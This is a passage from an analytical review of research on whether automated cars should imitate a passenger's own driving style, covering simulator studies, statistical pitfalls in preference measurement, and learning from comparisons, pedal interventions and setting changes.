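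Time pressure is easier to record. The software could use her calendar to tell mornings when she is running late from mornings when she is on time, and fit a separate weight on delay for each. In a simulator, researchers could set the arrival time, so her late drives would not also be the ones with different traffic.

A display in Marta's car could test whether she misjudges her following distance. It could show her that her headway is 0.8 seconds and that she would struggle to avoid the car ahead if it braked sharply. If she then falls back to 1.6 seconds and stays there, her old gap was probably at least partly a mistake. If she reads the display and stays at 0.8, she probably isn't misjudging the distance, but she may still be keeping that gap out of habit.

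## Whether people want to be driven the way they drive

Even a perfect estimate of Marta's priorities as a driver is useful to an automated car only if she has similar priorities as a passenger. Most systems that learn from demonstrations assume that she does. *Should my automated car drive as I do?* gives a theoretical reason for this assumption. Drivers try to keep several quantities, such as the distance and time between them and other cars, within a comfort zone that differs from person to person. A car that stays inside Marta's zone should therefore feel comfortable to her.

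But her comfort zone may change when she isn't driving. At a headway of 0.8 seconds, Marta relies on being able to brake the moment she sees brake lights, which a passenger can't do. As a passenger, she also no longer knows in advance when the car will brake or change lanes, and if she is reading, she may not even have seen the lorry that made it brake. Beggiato and colleagues count familiar manoeuvres, a feeling of control and perceived safety among the aspects of comfort that become important once the car drives itself.

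Marta may also value her time differently as a passenger. Her choices behind the lorry implied that she would accept about 3 seconds of delay to avoid one unit of closeness. If she can answer emails on the way, a second of delay may bother her only half as much, so she would accept about 6 seconds. The car should then stay behind the lorry instead of passing it, although she dislikes closeness no more than before.

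Basu and colleagues cite an experiment by Horswill and McKenna (1999) in which people preferred lower speeds when they were not in control. Drivers seem to expect such an effect. In *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics*, Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023) asked 42 Mercedes-Benz employees to rate their own driving from 1 (calm) to 5 (sporty). They rated it 2.62 on average, but thought a co-driver would rate the same driving 2.90.

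### A ride in one's own style

Basu and colleagues tested the assumption by letting people ride in a car that drove as they did, without telling them so. The 15 students first drove a simulated 9.6-mile track with 14 driving tasks. On a later day, they rode as passengers through four test tasks, each in four styles: their own recorded driving, another participant's driving, and aggressive and defensive reference styles produced by the researchers.

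In a pilot, people recognised their own driving from quirks of the simulator, such as stopping too early because the brake was stiff. To disguise it, the researchers adjusted the brake and steering, and smoothed the car's side-to-side movements on the expressway without changing its distance from other cars. They also changed the scenery and the surrounding vehicles, shuffled the tasks and styles, and never used the words "driving style" with the participants.

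For each task, participants rated every style on comfort, safety, similarity to their own driving, and how much they would like it for everyday use. Nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own on at least one task. On average, the preferred style was more defensive than the participant's own, and the difference was statistically significant (p = .012). This p-value is somewhat too low because the test treated about 60 choices as independent, although they came from only 15 people.

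The preference for more defensive driving did not hold on every task. In the table, a higher score means more defensive driving.

| Task | Aggressive car's score | Defensive car's score | Preferred style compared with own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking a car that slows down, then merging back | −0.77 | −0.22 | More aggressive on average, not significant |
| Overtaking while a fast car approaches, then merging into steady traffic | −0.89 | 1.33 | Significantly more defensive |
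| Approaching a red light, then turning left on green | −1.82 | 0.77 | Significantly more defensive |
| Turning right on green | −1.49 | 0.72 | No significant difference |

People's preferences may change with the driving context, as Basu and colleagues conclude, but the reference cars also changed between tasks. By the group's standards, a participant who always chose the defensive car would have picked a slightly aggressive car on the first task and a very defensive one on the second. Several participants preferred the defensive car on the first task, although they had driven more cautiously than it did. One complained that the replay of their own driving "gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

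Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive, which is the study's best-known result. On each task, between 80% and 93% of participants preferred the style they thought was closest to their own. The defensiveness of the style they preferred had a correlation of .86 with that of the style they thought was theirs. But between 46% and 67% of participants failed to identify their actual style, and the correlation between perceived and actual style was only .40.

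They describe perceived and actual style as having little correlation, but the link is about as strong as the .44 correlation between questionnaire answers and recorded driving that Simons-Morton and colleagues considered valid. Random guesses among four styles would have been wrong about 75% of the time, so participants did have some idea of how they drove.

Basu and colleagues do not report the correlation between preferred style and actual style, which is the most important one for a car that learns from demonstrations. The other two correlations imply only that it lies between about −.1 and .8. The study is therefore evidence that people want to be driven more cautiously than they drive, but it doesn't establish whether aggressive drivers want a more aggressive car than defensive drivers do.

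The researchers acknowledge that the simulator and the choice of styles limit the result. The simulator didn't move, so participants saw hard braking without feeling it, which probably made the aggressive car seem milder than it would on a road. They could choose from only four styles, which might not have included the one they wanted. The sample was also small and young, and students may not yet have the settled habits of older drivers.

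### Slower settings and an apparent reversal

*Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026) let participants adjust the car's driving themselves instead of choosing from a few preset styles. Fourteen people drove along a simulated motorway and then rode along it in automated mode. The simulator was a Volkswagen Golf cabin on a moving platform. During the automated ride, participants used a display to adjust how the car accelerated, followed and overtook other vehicles, and changed lanes, until they found its driving comfortable and acceptable.

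With the settings participants had chosen, the car drove at a lower average speed and with less jerk than they had, stayed closer to the lane centre and kept longer time headways. This agrees with the general result of Basu and colleagues, and participants in this study had more freedom to choose.

Some of the difference may come from the controller rather than from participants' preferences. Software can hold a lane and a speed more steadily than a person can, so even a sporty setting may produce less jerk than a person driving. The changes in speed and headway are better evidence of what participants wanted, although they also depend on the range of settings available. Everyone drove manually first, so some of the change could also come from getting used to the simulator.

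Shah and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that people's automated preferences were often inversely related to their manual driving. If so, Marta would want an especially cautious car because she tailgates, and a very cautious driver would want a fast one. The claim is based on cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ranges from 1 (the same direction) to −1 (opposite directions). Most participants had a negative value when the researchers compared the four features of their manual drive with those of their automated ride.

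The researchers standardised the features before the comparison, as in the calculation of Marta's defensiveness score, and the result depends on which average they subtracted. Suppose three people drive at 120, 125 and 130 km/h and choose speeds of 100, 105 and 110 km/h for an automated car. Each wants the car to go 20 km/h slower than they drive, so the fastest driver still chooses the highest automated speed. The next table shows these speeds standardised in two ways, using either one average for all six speeds (115 km/h) or separate averages for manual speeds (125 km/h) and automated speeds (105 km/h).

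| Driver | Manual / automated speed | Standardised together | Standardised separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 / 100 | +0.46 / −1.39 | −1.22 / −1.22 |
| B | 125 / 105 | +0.93 / −0.93 | 0 / 0 |
| C | 130 / 110 | +1.39 / −0.46 | +1.22 / +1.22 |

With only one feature, the cosine similarity is 1 if the two values have the same sign and −1 if their signs differ. If the manual and automated speeds are standardised together, all three drivers get −1, because every manual speed is above the common average and every automated speed is below it. If they are standardised separately, drivers A and C get 1, and B, who is exactly average both times, gets no value. Standardising the speeds together therefore makes the drivers' preferences look like a complete reversal of their own driving, when all three want a slower version of it.

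Shah and colleagues do not state whether they used separate averages for the manual and automated drives or a common one. They clustered the two sets of drives separately, which might suggest separate averages. But with a common average, a shift in the same direction on all four features would produce mostly negative similarities even without any reversal. If they did use separate averages, the negative values would mean that people who drove faster than the group tended to choose slower cars than the group. That would be a surprising result, and it would need more than 14 participants to support it. Until the method is clear, the study supports the shift towards caution but not the inverse relation.

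### A common shift, or no relation at all

Even if people want a car to drive more cautiously than they do, their own driving may still help predict the style they want. Recordings of Marta's driving would be useless for choosing her car's style only if the way people drive were unrelated to the way they want to be driven.

The difference shows up in a simple formula. Suppose again that drivers keep an average headway of 1.8 seconds, and that the average passenger wants 2.3:

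desired headway = 2.3 + b × (own headway − 1.8)

The number b shows how much of the difference between drivers remains when they become passengers. Marta keeps 0.8 seconds and Jonas 1.6.

| Value of b | Meaning | Marta wants | Jonas wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone wants half a second more | 1.3 s | 2.1 s |
| 0.5 | Differences between drivers shrink by half | 1.8 s | 2.2 s |
| 0 | Own driving predicts nothing | 2.3 s | 2.3 s |
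| −1 | The relation is reversed | 3.3 s | 2.5 s |

In all four cases, the average person wants a gap half a second longer than the one they keep themselves, so we can't tell which case is true from a study that reports only that people preferred a more defensive style. If b is 1, a car can copy each driver's gap and add half a second. If b is 0, it can give everyone a gap of 2.3 seconds without recording how they drive.

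Haselberger and colleagues provide more evidence of the average shift, this time for steering. In their study of driving context, 32 people completed rides on a simulated country road with more than 30 bends and four oncoming trucks, in clear weather and in rain. The car had four driving styles, three of them based on measurements of real drivers. The passive style cut corners little, accelerated gently and moved away from oncoming traffic. The sporty style cut corners and accelerated hard, and the third style followed the lane centre. The fourth replayed the participant's own steering, which the researchers had secretly recorded while participants thought they were learning the route.

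| Style | Ride comfort (out of 10) | Satisfaction (out of 10) | Trust in the system (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 8.40 | 8.34 | 3.95 |
| Lane centre | 7.92 | 7.94 | 3.89 |
| Own steering | 7.06 | 6.96 | 3.55 |
| Sporty | 5.80 | 5.73 | 3.04 |

The passive style scored better than the participants' own on all three ratings. Only 18% clearly recognised the replay as their own driving, and 23% saw no resemblance. Basu's students had the same difficulty. Comfort ratings also varied much more for the replay (standard deviation 2.46) than for the passive style (1.41), as we would expect if some people's steering makes a pleasant ride and other people's doesn't. Haselberger and colleagues conclude that the usual assumption holds for some people, but that most preferred the passive style.

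These averages still don't determine b. Even if everyone preferred the passive car, a sporty driver might have liked a slightly livelier version best, but that wasn't an option.

### Familiar and comfortable

A driving style can feel familiar without being comfortable. In *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles* (2022), Peng, Merat and colleagues asked 24 people to rate automated driving for comfort and for naturalness, which the instructions defined as closeness to the participant's own style. Participants rode along about five miles of rural and village road in a moving simulator at the University of Leeds, in three driving styles. Two were recordings of real people, one defensive and one aggressive, and the third came from a machine-learning program trained on ten other drivers. Participants rated the ride from −5 to +5 at 24 points along the route, with comfort and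 naturalness rated on separate days about a week apart.

The researchers also split the group by sensation seeking, a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys intense and risky experiences. People with high scores tend to drive faster. The next table gives odds ratios comparing the two human recordings. A value of 4 means the odds of a higher rating were four times as great for the defensive style as for the aggressive one.

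| Group | Comfort, defensive against aggressive | Naturalness, defensive against aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Low sensation seekers (13 people) | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| High sensation seekers (11 people) | 4.5 | 1.5 (not significant) |

High sensation seekers rated the aggressive style about as similar to their own driving as the defensive one, but much less comfortable. This fits badly with the correlation of .86 in Basu's study, where people nearly always preferred the style they thought was their own. The timing of the ratings may explain the difference. Basu's participants rated preference and similarity in the same interview, so those who had enjoyed a ride could easily say it was like their own driving. The sensation seekers gave the two ratings a week apart, which makes this less likely. If this explanation is right, Basu's participants may have judged a style to be like their own partly because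 they had enjoyed it.

The comparison also has weaknesses. Each style was a recording of one person's driving, so the ratings may reflect something particular to those two drives. The odds ratio for naturalness was significant in only one group, but with so few people this doesn't establish a difference between the groups. Nobody rode in a replay of their own driving, so the study used sensation seeking as a proxy for driving style.

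A later analysis, *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving* (Peng, Wei and Solernou, 2025), calculated how much the automated car's driving differed from each participant's own on every section of the same route. Participants rated the rides as more comfortable and more natural when the two were similar in speed, forward jerk, position in the lane and rate of turning. This is the most direct evidence that b is above zero, since people's own driving helped predict which rides they found comfortable.

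However, Peng (2024) notes in a doctoral thesis that the analysis reuses data from an earlier chapter's experiment, which appears to be the one with the 24 participants, so it is not an independent study. The same people seem to have preferred the defensive car overall and also found driving more comfortable when it resembled their own. The two results are compatible if people with different driving styles each want a car that drives more cautiously than they do. But similarity could also predict comfort simply because most participants drove more like the defensive car than the aggressive one. The defensive car would then be both more similar to them and more comfortable, whatever their individual tastes.

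### Drivers on a real motorway

Vasile and colleagues had 42 participants drive a Mercedes S-Class along a 71-kilometre route on the motorways near Stuttgart. The researchers asked them to drive normally for the first half and to demonstrate how they would like an automated car to drive for the second. They scored the driving from 0 (very defensive) to 1 (very aggressive), based on top speed, the typical gap to the car in front, and the share of time spent following closely or speeding. The average score was 0.38 for normal driving and 0.36 for the demonstration, a difference that was not significant.

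Learning a driver's preferred style from their own driving assumes that they want to be driven the way they drive. But a passenger lacks the driver's control and forewarning of what the car will do, and this may change which style they prefer in ways that their own driving doesn't show. Basu and colleagues similarly argue that people can show how they drive, but perhaps not how they want to be driven.

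The second part of the study supports this doubt. The same people rode the route in the passenger seat while driver-assistance software controlled the car about three quarters of the time and a safety driver did the rest. The car kept to the speed limits and scored 0.18, far more defensive than the average demonstration. Even so, 26 of the 42 participants said afterwards that they would choose this style for an automated car, either alone or as one of several. Only 23 participants normally drove in a similar way, so at least three of the 26 accepted a style clearly more defensive than their own.

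The ratings during the ride weakly suggest the opposite. On a scale from −3 to +3, the 23 participants who drove like the car rated its comfort 2.26 on average, and the 19 more aggressive drivers rated it 1.83. Driving style was not related to how safe participants felt. Vasile and colleagues conclude that a driver's own style can help make an automated car more comfortable, and suggest that a car much more cautious than an aggressive driver may put that driver off.

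That would again mean b is above zero, but the evidence is weak. The rank correlation between comfort ratings and the difference in style was only .09. It was significant because the study collected more than 2,500 ratings, many of them from the same people. All participants also experienced only one automated style, so the study can't show whether aggressive drivers would have been more comfortable in a livelier car or are harder to please in any car.

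Vasile's participants knew roughly how they drove, as their self-ratings had a rank correlation of .49 with the recorded score. Basu's students and Haselberger's participants struggled to recognise their own driving, but recognising a disguised recording after a few minutes is harder than placing oneself between calm and sporty. People can therefore have a fair idea of their style and still fail to recognise it as passengers.

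### Why the results differ

Haselberger and colleagues list four studies in which people preferred their own driving style and two, including Basu's, in which they didn't. Differences between the experiments may explain much of this disagreement.

Whether people prefer their own style may depend on the driving task. According to Vasile and colleagues, participants in a 2016 lane-change study by Griesche and co-workers preferred their own style. Basu's participants also showed no wish for extra caution on the first overtaking task. A passenger may want the car to stay well behind a lorry but change lanes promptly, because a hesitant lane change takes longer and may miss the gap in traffic. A single setting for overall caution would not suit that passenger.

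Preferences also vary with age. According to Peng and colleagues' summary, a simulator study by Hartwich and colleagues (2018) found that drivers aged 25 to 35 favoured a replay of their own driving, while those aged 65 to 84 preferred the younger group's faster driving. The older group's preference is an exception to the shift towards caution. Older people may drive slowly because their reactions or eyesight have declined, and an automated car doesn't share those limits. Their slow driving would then reflect their abilities more than their wishes.

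Vasile and colleagues mention three further results on age. In one study, younger and older people both preferred a younger driver's style. In another, younger drivers preferred a defensive style and rejected their own most strongly. In a third, older drivers preferred their own style to a more aggressive one. These results would be consistent if most people wanted a moderate style. Fast drivers would then prefer a car that drives slower than they do, and slow drivers would prefer one that drives faster, up to a point.

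More recent interviews do not contradict this. In *How do older passengers of automated vehicles experience comfort on road?*, Peng, Öztürk and colleagues (2026) took 27 people over 60 on a 20-minute ride through and around Delft in a van that participants believed was driving itself, though a hidden driver controlled it. The interviews suggested that older passengers need smooth, cautious driving that anticipates events. An older passenger can want that and still want to go faster than she drives herself. But the drivers were all told to drive smoothly, so participants could not compare this with a brisker ride. Peng and colleagues also warn that "defensive" may mean braking gently in one study, keeping a long gap in another and staying below the speed limit in a third.

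People may accept more aggressive driving in a simulator because nobody can get hurt and, if the simulator doesn't move, they feel no jolts. Both effects should make people less cautious in the laboratory than on the road, so they can't easily explain why Basu's students wanted more caution. However, passengers who have never ridden in an automated car may want extra caution until they trust it. Haselberger and colleagues expect that people may accept more aggressive driving as they gain trust, but a study with one or two short rides can't measure that change.

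Some preferences between automated systems may have little to do with driving style. In *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation*, drivers preferred the more highly automated of two systems even though its path through a lane change was quite different from their own. The study suggests that they liked not having to intervene. A person who chooses an automated car for that reason may tolerate a range of styles.

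How researchers replay a participant's own style probably matters most. Basu and colleagues reproduced speed, braking and distances, and smoothed the steering. Haselberger and colleagues reproduced only the steering, because software had controlled speed and braking even during the manual drive. A replay of Marta's driving in that experiment would have included how she steers through bends, but not her 0.8-second headway.

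A replay also includes mistakes. If Marta drifts towards the verge while looking at the radio, the replay will drift too, and she may dislike it for that reason alone. A car that had learned her priorities from many drives would leave out most of these mistakes. Low ratings for a replay are therefore weaker evidence against learned driving styles than they seem.

A single recording also makes b look smaller than it is. In the earlier example, one trip had a weight of only 41% in the estimate of a driver's usual headway, because headways vary from trip to trip. Suppose every passenger wanted exactly their usual headway, so that b was really 1. An experiment that recorded each person on one trip would then find a b of about 0.41. Someone who happened to follow closely that day would seem to want more distance as a passenger, although she only wanted her usual gap. This effect lowers the estimate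 of b but doesn't change the average, so it can't explain why groups as a whole preferred more defensive driving.

Measuring b properly would require recording each driver several times and letting them set the headway freely as a passenger, preferably more than once. The drivers would have to range from very defensive to very aggressive, and the car would need settings beyond both ends of that range. Such an experiment could show whether Marta, who keeps a gap of 0.8 seconds, wants a shorter gap than Jonas when both are passengers.

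## Correcting the observed style with feedback

If people's own driving only roughly predicts how they want to be driven, a car can start from Marta's recorded style and adjust it based on her reactions as a passenger. This requires a style that engineers can change in a controlled way and a signal from her about which change she wants. MAVERIC meets the first requirement because it can make an imitated style more or less aggressive.

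### Shifting an imitated style

MAVERIC describes each driver with an embedding of only three numbers, because Schrum and colleagues found that using more hardly improved its predictions. From these numbers and the current traffic, neural networks predict the driver's speed, following distance and lane-change timing. Conventional controllers then operate the car within safety limits.

To train the networks, the researchers had 30 people drive for ten minutes in a moving simulator, on a highway with light traffic. Four of them were professional drivers who also demonstrated an aggressive and a cautious style. In a second study with 24 people, the researchers left the networks unchanged and fitted only the three numbers to each person's drive.

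The axis of aggressiveness is the direction in which a driver's predicted score on the Aggressive Driving Behavior Scale (11 to 55 points) rises fastest. In the second study, participants rode in one car that used their own embedding and two that used versions the researchers had moved up or down this axis by 15 points, or as far as the scale allowed.

The imitation matched participants' average speed with 93.6% accuracy, and their time headway and number of lane changes with about 80%. The speed figure is less impressive than it looks, because if accuracy means 100% minus the percentage error, a car that always drove at 65 mph would score 92% for someone who drives at 60. Stronger evidence is that the imitation was closer to participants' own driving on every measure than either shifted style was. Participants also noticed the shifts, rating the cautious car less aggressive than the imitation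 and the aggressive car more aggressive.

Because a questionnaire defines the axis, the axis follows people's opinions of themselves more closely than their driving. Position on the axis correlated at .92 with participants' self-rated aggressiveness, but at only .49 with their average speed. It did not correlate significantly with the smallest distance they kept behind a slower car, which Schrum and colleagues explain by noting that drivers on this road could always overtake instead of following. But if Marta moved her car towards "cautious", it might drive more slowly and change lanes less often while still leaving the short gap that she dislikes as a passenger.

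More than 20% of participants preferred the aggressive car to the imitation of their own style, and more than 25% preferred the cautious one, though the shares varied by question. Nine of the 24 found the aggressive car more comfortable than the imitation, and 15 rated the cautious car at least as competent as the imitation. Participants who scored high on conscientiousness (being responsible and dependable) tended to rate the cautious car as more competent than the imitation, with a strong correlation of .71. Those who described themselves as fast drivers rated the aggressive car more highly, which conflicts with earlier findings that aggressive drivers want a calmer car. Schrum and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. They compared several traits with several ratings in only 24 people, so some of the links may be due to chance.

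MAVERIC moved everyone by the same 15 points along the axis and left finding the right amount for each person to future work. A personality test might provide a first guess, but a passenger's reactions are more direct evidence.

### Choosing between two drives

One way to collect such reactions is to show a person two short drives and ask which they prefer. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, proposed this for behaviour that people find hard to demonstrate or to score. The answers follow a logistic choice formula, which is the exponential rule of inverse reinforcement learning with only two options:

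P(A preferred to B) = exp(reward of A) / (exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B))

Suppose Marta's driving suggests that she would accept 3 seconds of delay to avoid one unit of closeness, but engineers think that as a passenger she might accept 6, which would halve her weight on delay. They give the 3-second figure a probability of 70% and the 6-second figure 30%. The car then shows her two clips of itself behind a slow lorry. In one it waits and loses 8 seconds, and in the other it cuts in at once but gets two units closer to other cars. If the 3-second figure is right, waiting is worse for her than cutting in by 8 × 0.47 − 2 × 1.43 = 0.90, and the chance that she chooses the clip where the car waits is 1 / (1 + exp(0.90)), or 29%.

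| | 3 seconds per unit | 6 seconds per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on delay | 0.47 | 0.235 |
| Weight on closeness | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Chance that she chooses waiting | 29% | 73% |
| Probability before her answer | 70% | 30% |
| Product of the last two rows | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Probability after she chooses waiting | 48% | 52% |

The last row shows each product divided by the sum of the two. If she answers a second such question the same way, the probability of the 6-second figure rises to 73%.

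Sadigh and colleagues choose each question so that the answer should rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible. In a simulated driving task, this found the right reward faster than choosing questions without regard to earlier answers. But *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) proves that this rule gives the highest possible score to a useless question, a choice between two identical drives. This happens because the rule favours questions whose answers are hard to predict, and a choice between identical drives is as hard to predict as any.

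Their alternative also considers how sure the person would be:

information gained = (uncertainty about the answer now) − (average uncertainty if the weights were known)

A question's value is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Once the two figures for Marta are about equally likely, the lorry question is worth 0.14 bits. If the clips differ twice as much, so that waiting adds 16 seconds and avoids four units of closeness, the chance that she chooses waiting is 14% under one figure and 88% under the other. The question is then worth 0.44 bits, and she will find it easier to answer. A question with two identical clips is worth nothing. Bıyık and colleagues tried both rules on 15 people in a driving simulation. Participants found the new rule's questions easier and could more often tell the two drives apart.

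Comparisons take up the user's time because each answer provides at most one bit of information, and usually much less, so many answers are needed. In one experiment with a robot arm, participants also had to wait about 45 seconds for each question. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* describes a method from 2024 that prepares several questions at once, which shortens the wait but may require more questions. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) proposes also asking users which feature mattered, such as speed or the distance to other cars, to get more information from each question. In a laboratory study, participants preferred the driving style learned this way to one learned from comparisons alone.

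People's answers about clips can mislead if their choices depend on something the engineers didn't measure. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) added a feature learned by a neural network to the hand-made ones, which improved predictions of people's choices. The learned feature doesn't address the difference between watching and riding, because answers about clips are stated preferences based on how the ride looks.

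### Adjustable weights without questions

*Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula without asking the passenger anything. Its cost function has adjustable weights on speed, comfort and motion sickness, and a fixed weight on collision risk. The software compares two rides, treats the one with the higher average emotion score as preferred, and updates the adjustable weights accordingly. In a real car, the score would have to come from sensors that monitor the passenger.

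Collision risk has a fixed weight of half the total, but the trade-off between speed and safety still changes with the three adjustable weights, which share the other half. Risk initially counts three times as much as speed, but for a passenger who cares only about speed, the two would count almost equally. A separate safety check therefore overrides the planner when it predicts a collision or a departure from the road, which happened in 1.6% of the time steps during learning.

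The researchers tested the method on three invented passengers, each with three levels of susceptibility to motion sickness. The average emotion score improved in seven of the nine cases, and no collisions occurred. But the researchers generated the emotions with formulas, so they assumed, rather than tested, that a passenger's mood reflects their opinion of the driving. A real passenger may look unhappy for an unrelated reason, such as an email. Even a reliable score can leave the weights unclear, because hard braking is uncomfortable and also worsens motion sickness, and the score doesn't show which of the two bothered the passenger.

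### Takeovers and pedal presses

Drivers already give feedback to driver-assistance systems whenever they press a pedal or change the set speed. *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* (2024) cites an estimate that drivers take over voluntarily about once every four miles. A takeover suggests that something was wrong but doesn't identify the problem.

*An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024) covers 17 commuters who drove to work for a week in a Porsche with predictive cruise control. The system uses map data to choose the speed and keeps to the limit, while the driver steers. The drivers intervened 3,335 times, or once every 1.7 minutes, and recorded a spoken explanation after each intervention. The table gives each driver equal weight.

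| Reason for intervening | Share |
|---|---|
| Personal preference | 53.7% |
| Traffic that the system can't handle, such as red lights | 27.7% |
| Wrong map or sensor data | 12.3% |
| Accidental, unknown or other | 6.0% |

Software that treated every intervention as a wish for a different style would therefore be wrong almost half the time. Most of the interventions that did express a preference concerned speed, and drivers usually wanted to go faster. This is consistent with the studies in which passengers wanted more caution, because the cruise control was already cautious and these people were still steering. Only about 1% of interventions changed how the car followed others, although this excludes changes to the gap setting. Marta's use of the pedals may therefore reveal a lot about her preferred speed but very little about the gap she wants.

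In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) built a version of this cruise control that learns from interventions. People react late, so the algorithm extends each pedal press backwards in time by half its length, up to 3 seconds. They also overreact, so it sets the new speed halfway between the system's speed and the driver's. If the system takes a stretch of road at 80 km/h and Marta accelerates to 100, it will drive at about 90 next time. If she accelerates to 100 again, it will drive at about 95 the time after. The algorithm adopts changes to the set speed in full.

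In a moving simulator, 43 regular users of driver assistance drove the same 4.5-kilometre rural road several times, first with the standard system and then with the adaptive one.

| | Standard | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction (out of 5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the speeds (out of 5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Share of time with an intervention active | 55% | 23% |

Practice may explain some of the improvement, because everyone used the standard system first. Interventions also fell partly because a raised set speed counted as an intervention for as long as it lasted, but no longer counted once the adaptive system had stored it. Still, 40 of the 43 participants rated the adaptive system's speeds more highly, which is good evidence that a car can learn from such corrections. The system also learned from accidental corrections, which the affected drivers found irritating to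 undo. The researchers suggest sorting interventions by cause and learning only from those that a driver repeats in the same place.

Learning only from repeated corrections would not exclude those caused by distrust. Suppose Marta brakes behind the lorry every morning because she isn't sure that the car has detected it. The software would learn to keep a longer gap, although she only needs a symbol on the display confirming that the car has detected the lorry. Once she trusts the car, she may find the longer gap annoying. *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation* (Sajedinia, Akash and colleagues, 2022), a simulator study, found that trust played an important role in both the style people preferred and their takeovers. Driving style may also affect trust, since *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* cites studies in which people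 lost trust in a car that drove differently from them.

Inaction can also be misleading, because some learning methods treat every stretch without an intervention as acceptable, when the passenger may be asleep or may have given up correcting the car. Pressing a pedal takes little effort, but users have to watch the road and can correct the car only after it has done something they dislike. Among the commuters, those who intervened more often per minute tended to be less satisfied, with a correlation of −.60.

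### Settings adjusted during the ride

Unlike pressing a brake pedal, changing a setting shows which aspect of the driving the passenger wants to change. In *Investigation of Graphical User Interfaces for Online Driving Style Customization*, Trende, Krefting and colleagues (2023) had 11 people ride on simulated rural roads for 15 minutes with a simple touchscreen menu, then 15 more with a more detailed one. They all started from a preset called "relaxed".

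With the detailed menu, participants changed the headway and three overtaking settings about 18 times in total, not counting speed changes. That is a lot of adjusting for a 15-minute ride, although ten of the 11 preferred this menu to the simple one. By the researchers' criterion, eight of the 11 settled on a style before the end. The criterion was lenient because it averaged the times of a person's last changes to the different settings, so someone still adjusting one setting in the final minute could count as settled.

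Even a carefully chosen setting may not reflect a stable preference. The same people set an average headway of 1.8 seconds on the first ride and 1.6 seconds on the second. They may have grown more confident, or adjusted the headway differently because they could now change other settings too. The preset probably also influenced them, since it was 1.6 seconds.

Their choices also didn't fit on a single scale. On the second ride, participants had the car begin overtaking from further back than the preset, which is more defensive. But they also let it move sideways more briskly and return to its lane after 15 metres instead of 20, which is sportier. Neither MAVERIC's axis nor Liu and colleagues' slider can represent this combination. Separate settings can, but Trende and colleagues expect that people with little interest in technology won't want to adjust so many.

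### Spoken requests

A spoken request takes the passenger less effort than a menu and can include a reason. "You're too close to that lorry" identifies both the feature and the situation, while "I'm late today" suggests a change for that trip only. "Drive more calmly" is harder to use because it could mean a lower speed, a longer gap or gentler braking. If the car adjusts the wrong one, the ride may become slower but no more comfortable.

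Passengers may also not know what is bothering them. *Identifying Preferred Driving Styles of Automated Vehicles Through Drivers’ Feedback* (2025) notes that little is known about how drivers identify the style they prefer and communicate it to a car. *Adaptive Modeling of User Preferences for Self-Driving Behaviors* (2025) proposes a system that learns preferences through conversation, and reports strong demand for customisable cars in a North American survey. However, people who want to customise a car may not ask for the ride they would enjoy.

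Wang and colleagues tested Drive My Way, the system that matches questionnaire profiles to behaviour, by showing evaluators clips of a car driving under conservative, neutral and aggressive instructions. The evaluators judged whether the driving matched the instruction, and rated it above the driving of two rival systems. To find out whether a request reflects what a passenger wants, researchers would also have to ask the passenger whether the ride had improved.

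### What recorded driving adds to feedback

Feedback can work without recordings of manual driving. The adaptive cruise control started from the manufacturer's speeds, and most drivers were more satisfied after only a few drives. Recordings are therefore worth collecting only if they provide a better starting point or reduce the number of corrections.

Bıyık and colleagues measured such a saving in a driving simulation. With one demonstration, ten questions brought the estimate as close to the true weights as 30 questions without one. However, the users were computer programs, and the demonstration was the best possible drive under the reward the system was trying to learn. Marta's equivalent would be to demonstrate exactly how she wants to be driven, which her commute doesn't do. In a simulated robot-arm task, where good demonstrations are harder to give, the system learned more slowly with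 three demonstrations than with one. The researchers explain that poor demonstrations can make the system more confident in a wrong estimate.

Marta's recordings could have the same effect. In the lorry example, each time she chooses waiting, the odds that the 6-second figure is right rise about 2.5-fold. If that figure is right and she always chooses waiting, the car needs three answers to become 90% sure of it from an even start, and four if it starts 70% sure of the 3-second figure. It would need eight if months of recordings had made the engineers 99% sure of the 3-second figure. If the 3-second figure is right and she always chooses cutting in, the car needs three answers from an even start and two from the 70% start. The recordings therefore reduce the number of questions if she wants to be driven as she drives, and increase it if she doesn't.

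The benefit also depends on how engineers turn the recordings into a starting point. Suppose Marta keeps a headway of 0.8 seconds when she drives, 1 second less than the average driver, but wants 1.5 seconds as a passenger. A car that copies her driving would start 0.7 seconds too short, which is hardly better than starting at the average passenger's 2.3 seconds, 0.8 seconds too long. If research on other people had shown that half of the difference between drivers remains when they become passengers, her car would start 0.5 seconds below the passenger average, at 1.8 seconds, and be only 0.3 seconds off.

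None of these experiments started some real passengers with their own style and others with an average one, then counted the corrections each group made. The simulation makes it plausible that recordings reduce the number of questions, but we don't know by how much for a real passenger. The recordings should become less useful with every ride for anything Marta corrects often, such as speed on her commute. They should stay useful longer for situations that rarely produce feedback, such as a difficult merge she meets once a month.

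## What ordinary driving shows about concern for other road users

Feedback from the passenger seat can help a car suit Marta, but the car's driving also affects other people. When she pulls out into a small gap to pass a lorry, she saves several seconds, and the driver behind her may have to brake. When she stops for someone at the kerb, she loses a few seconds so that the pedestrian can cross sooner. A driver's speed, the gaps she accepts and when she yields all affect how time and risk are divided between her and the people around her, so ordinary driving has moral content even when nothing goes wrong.

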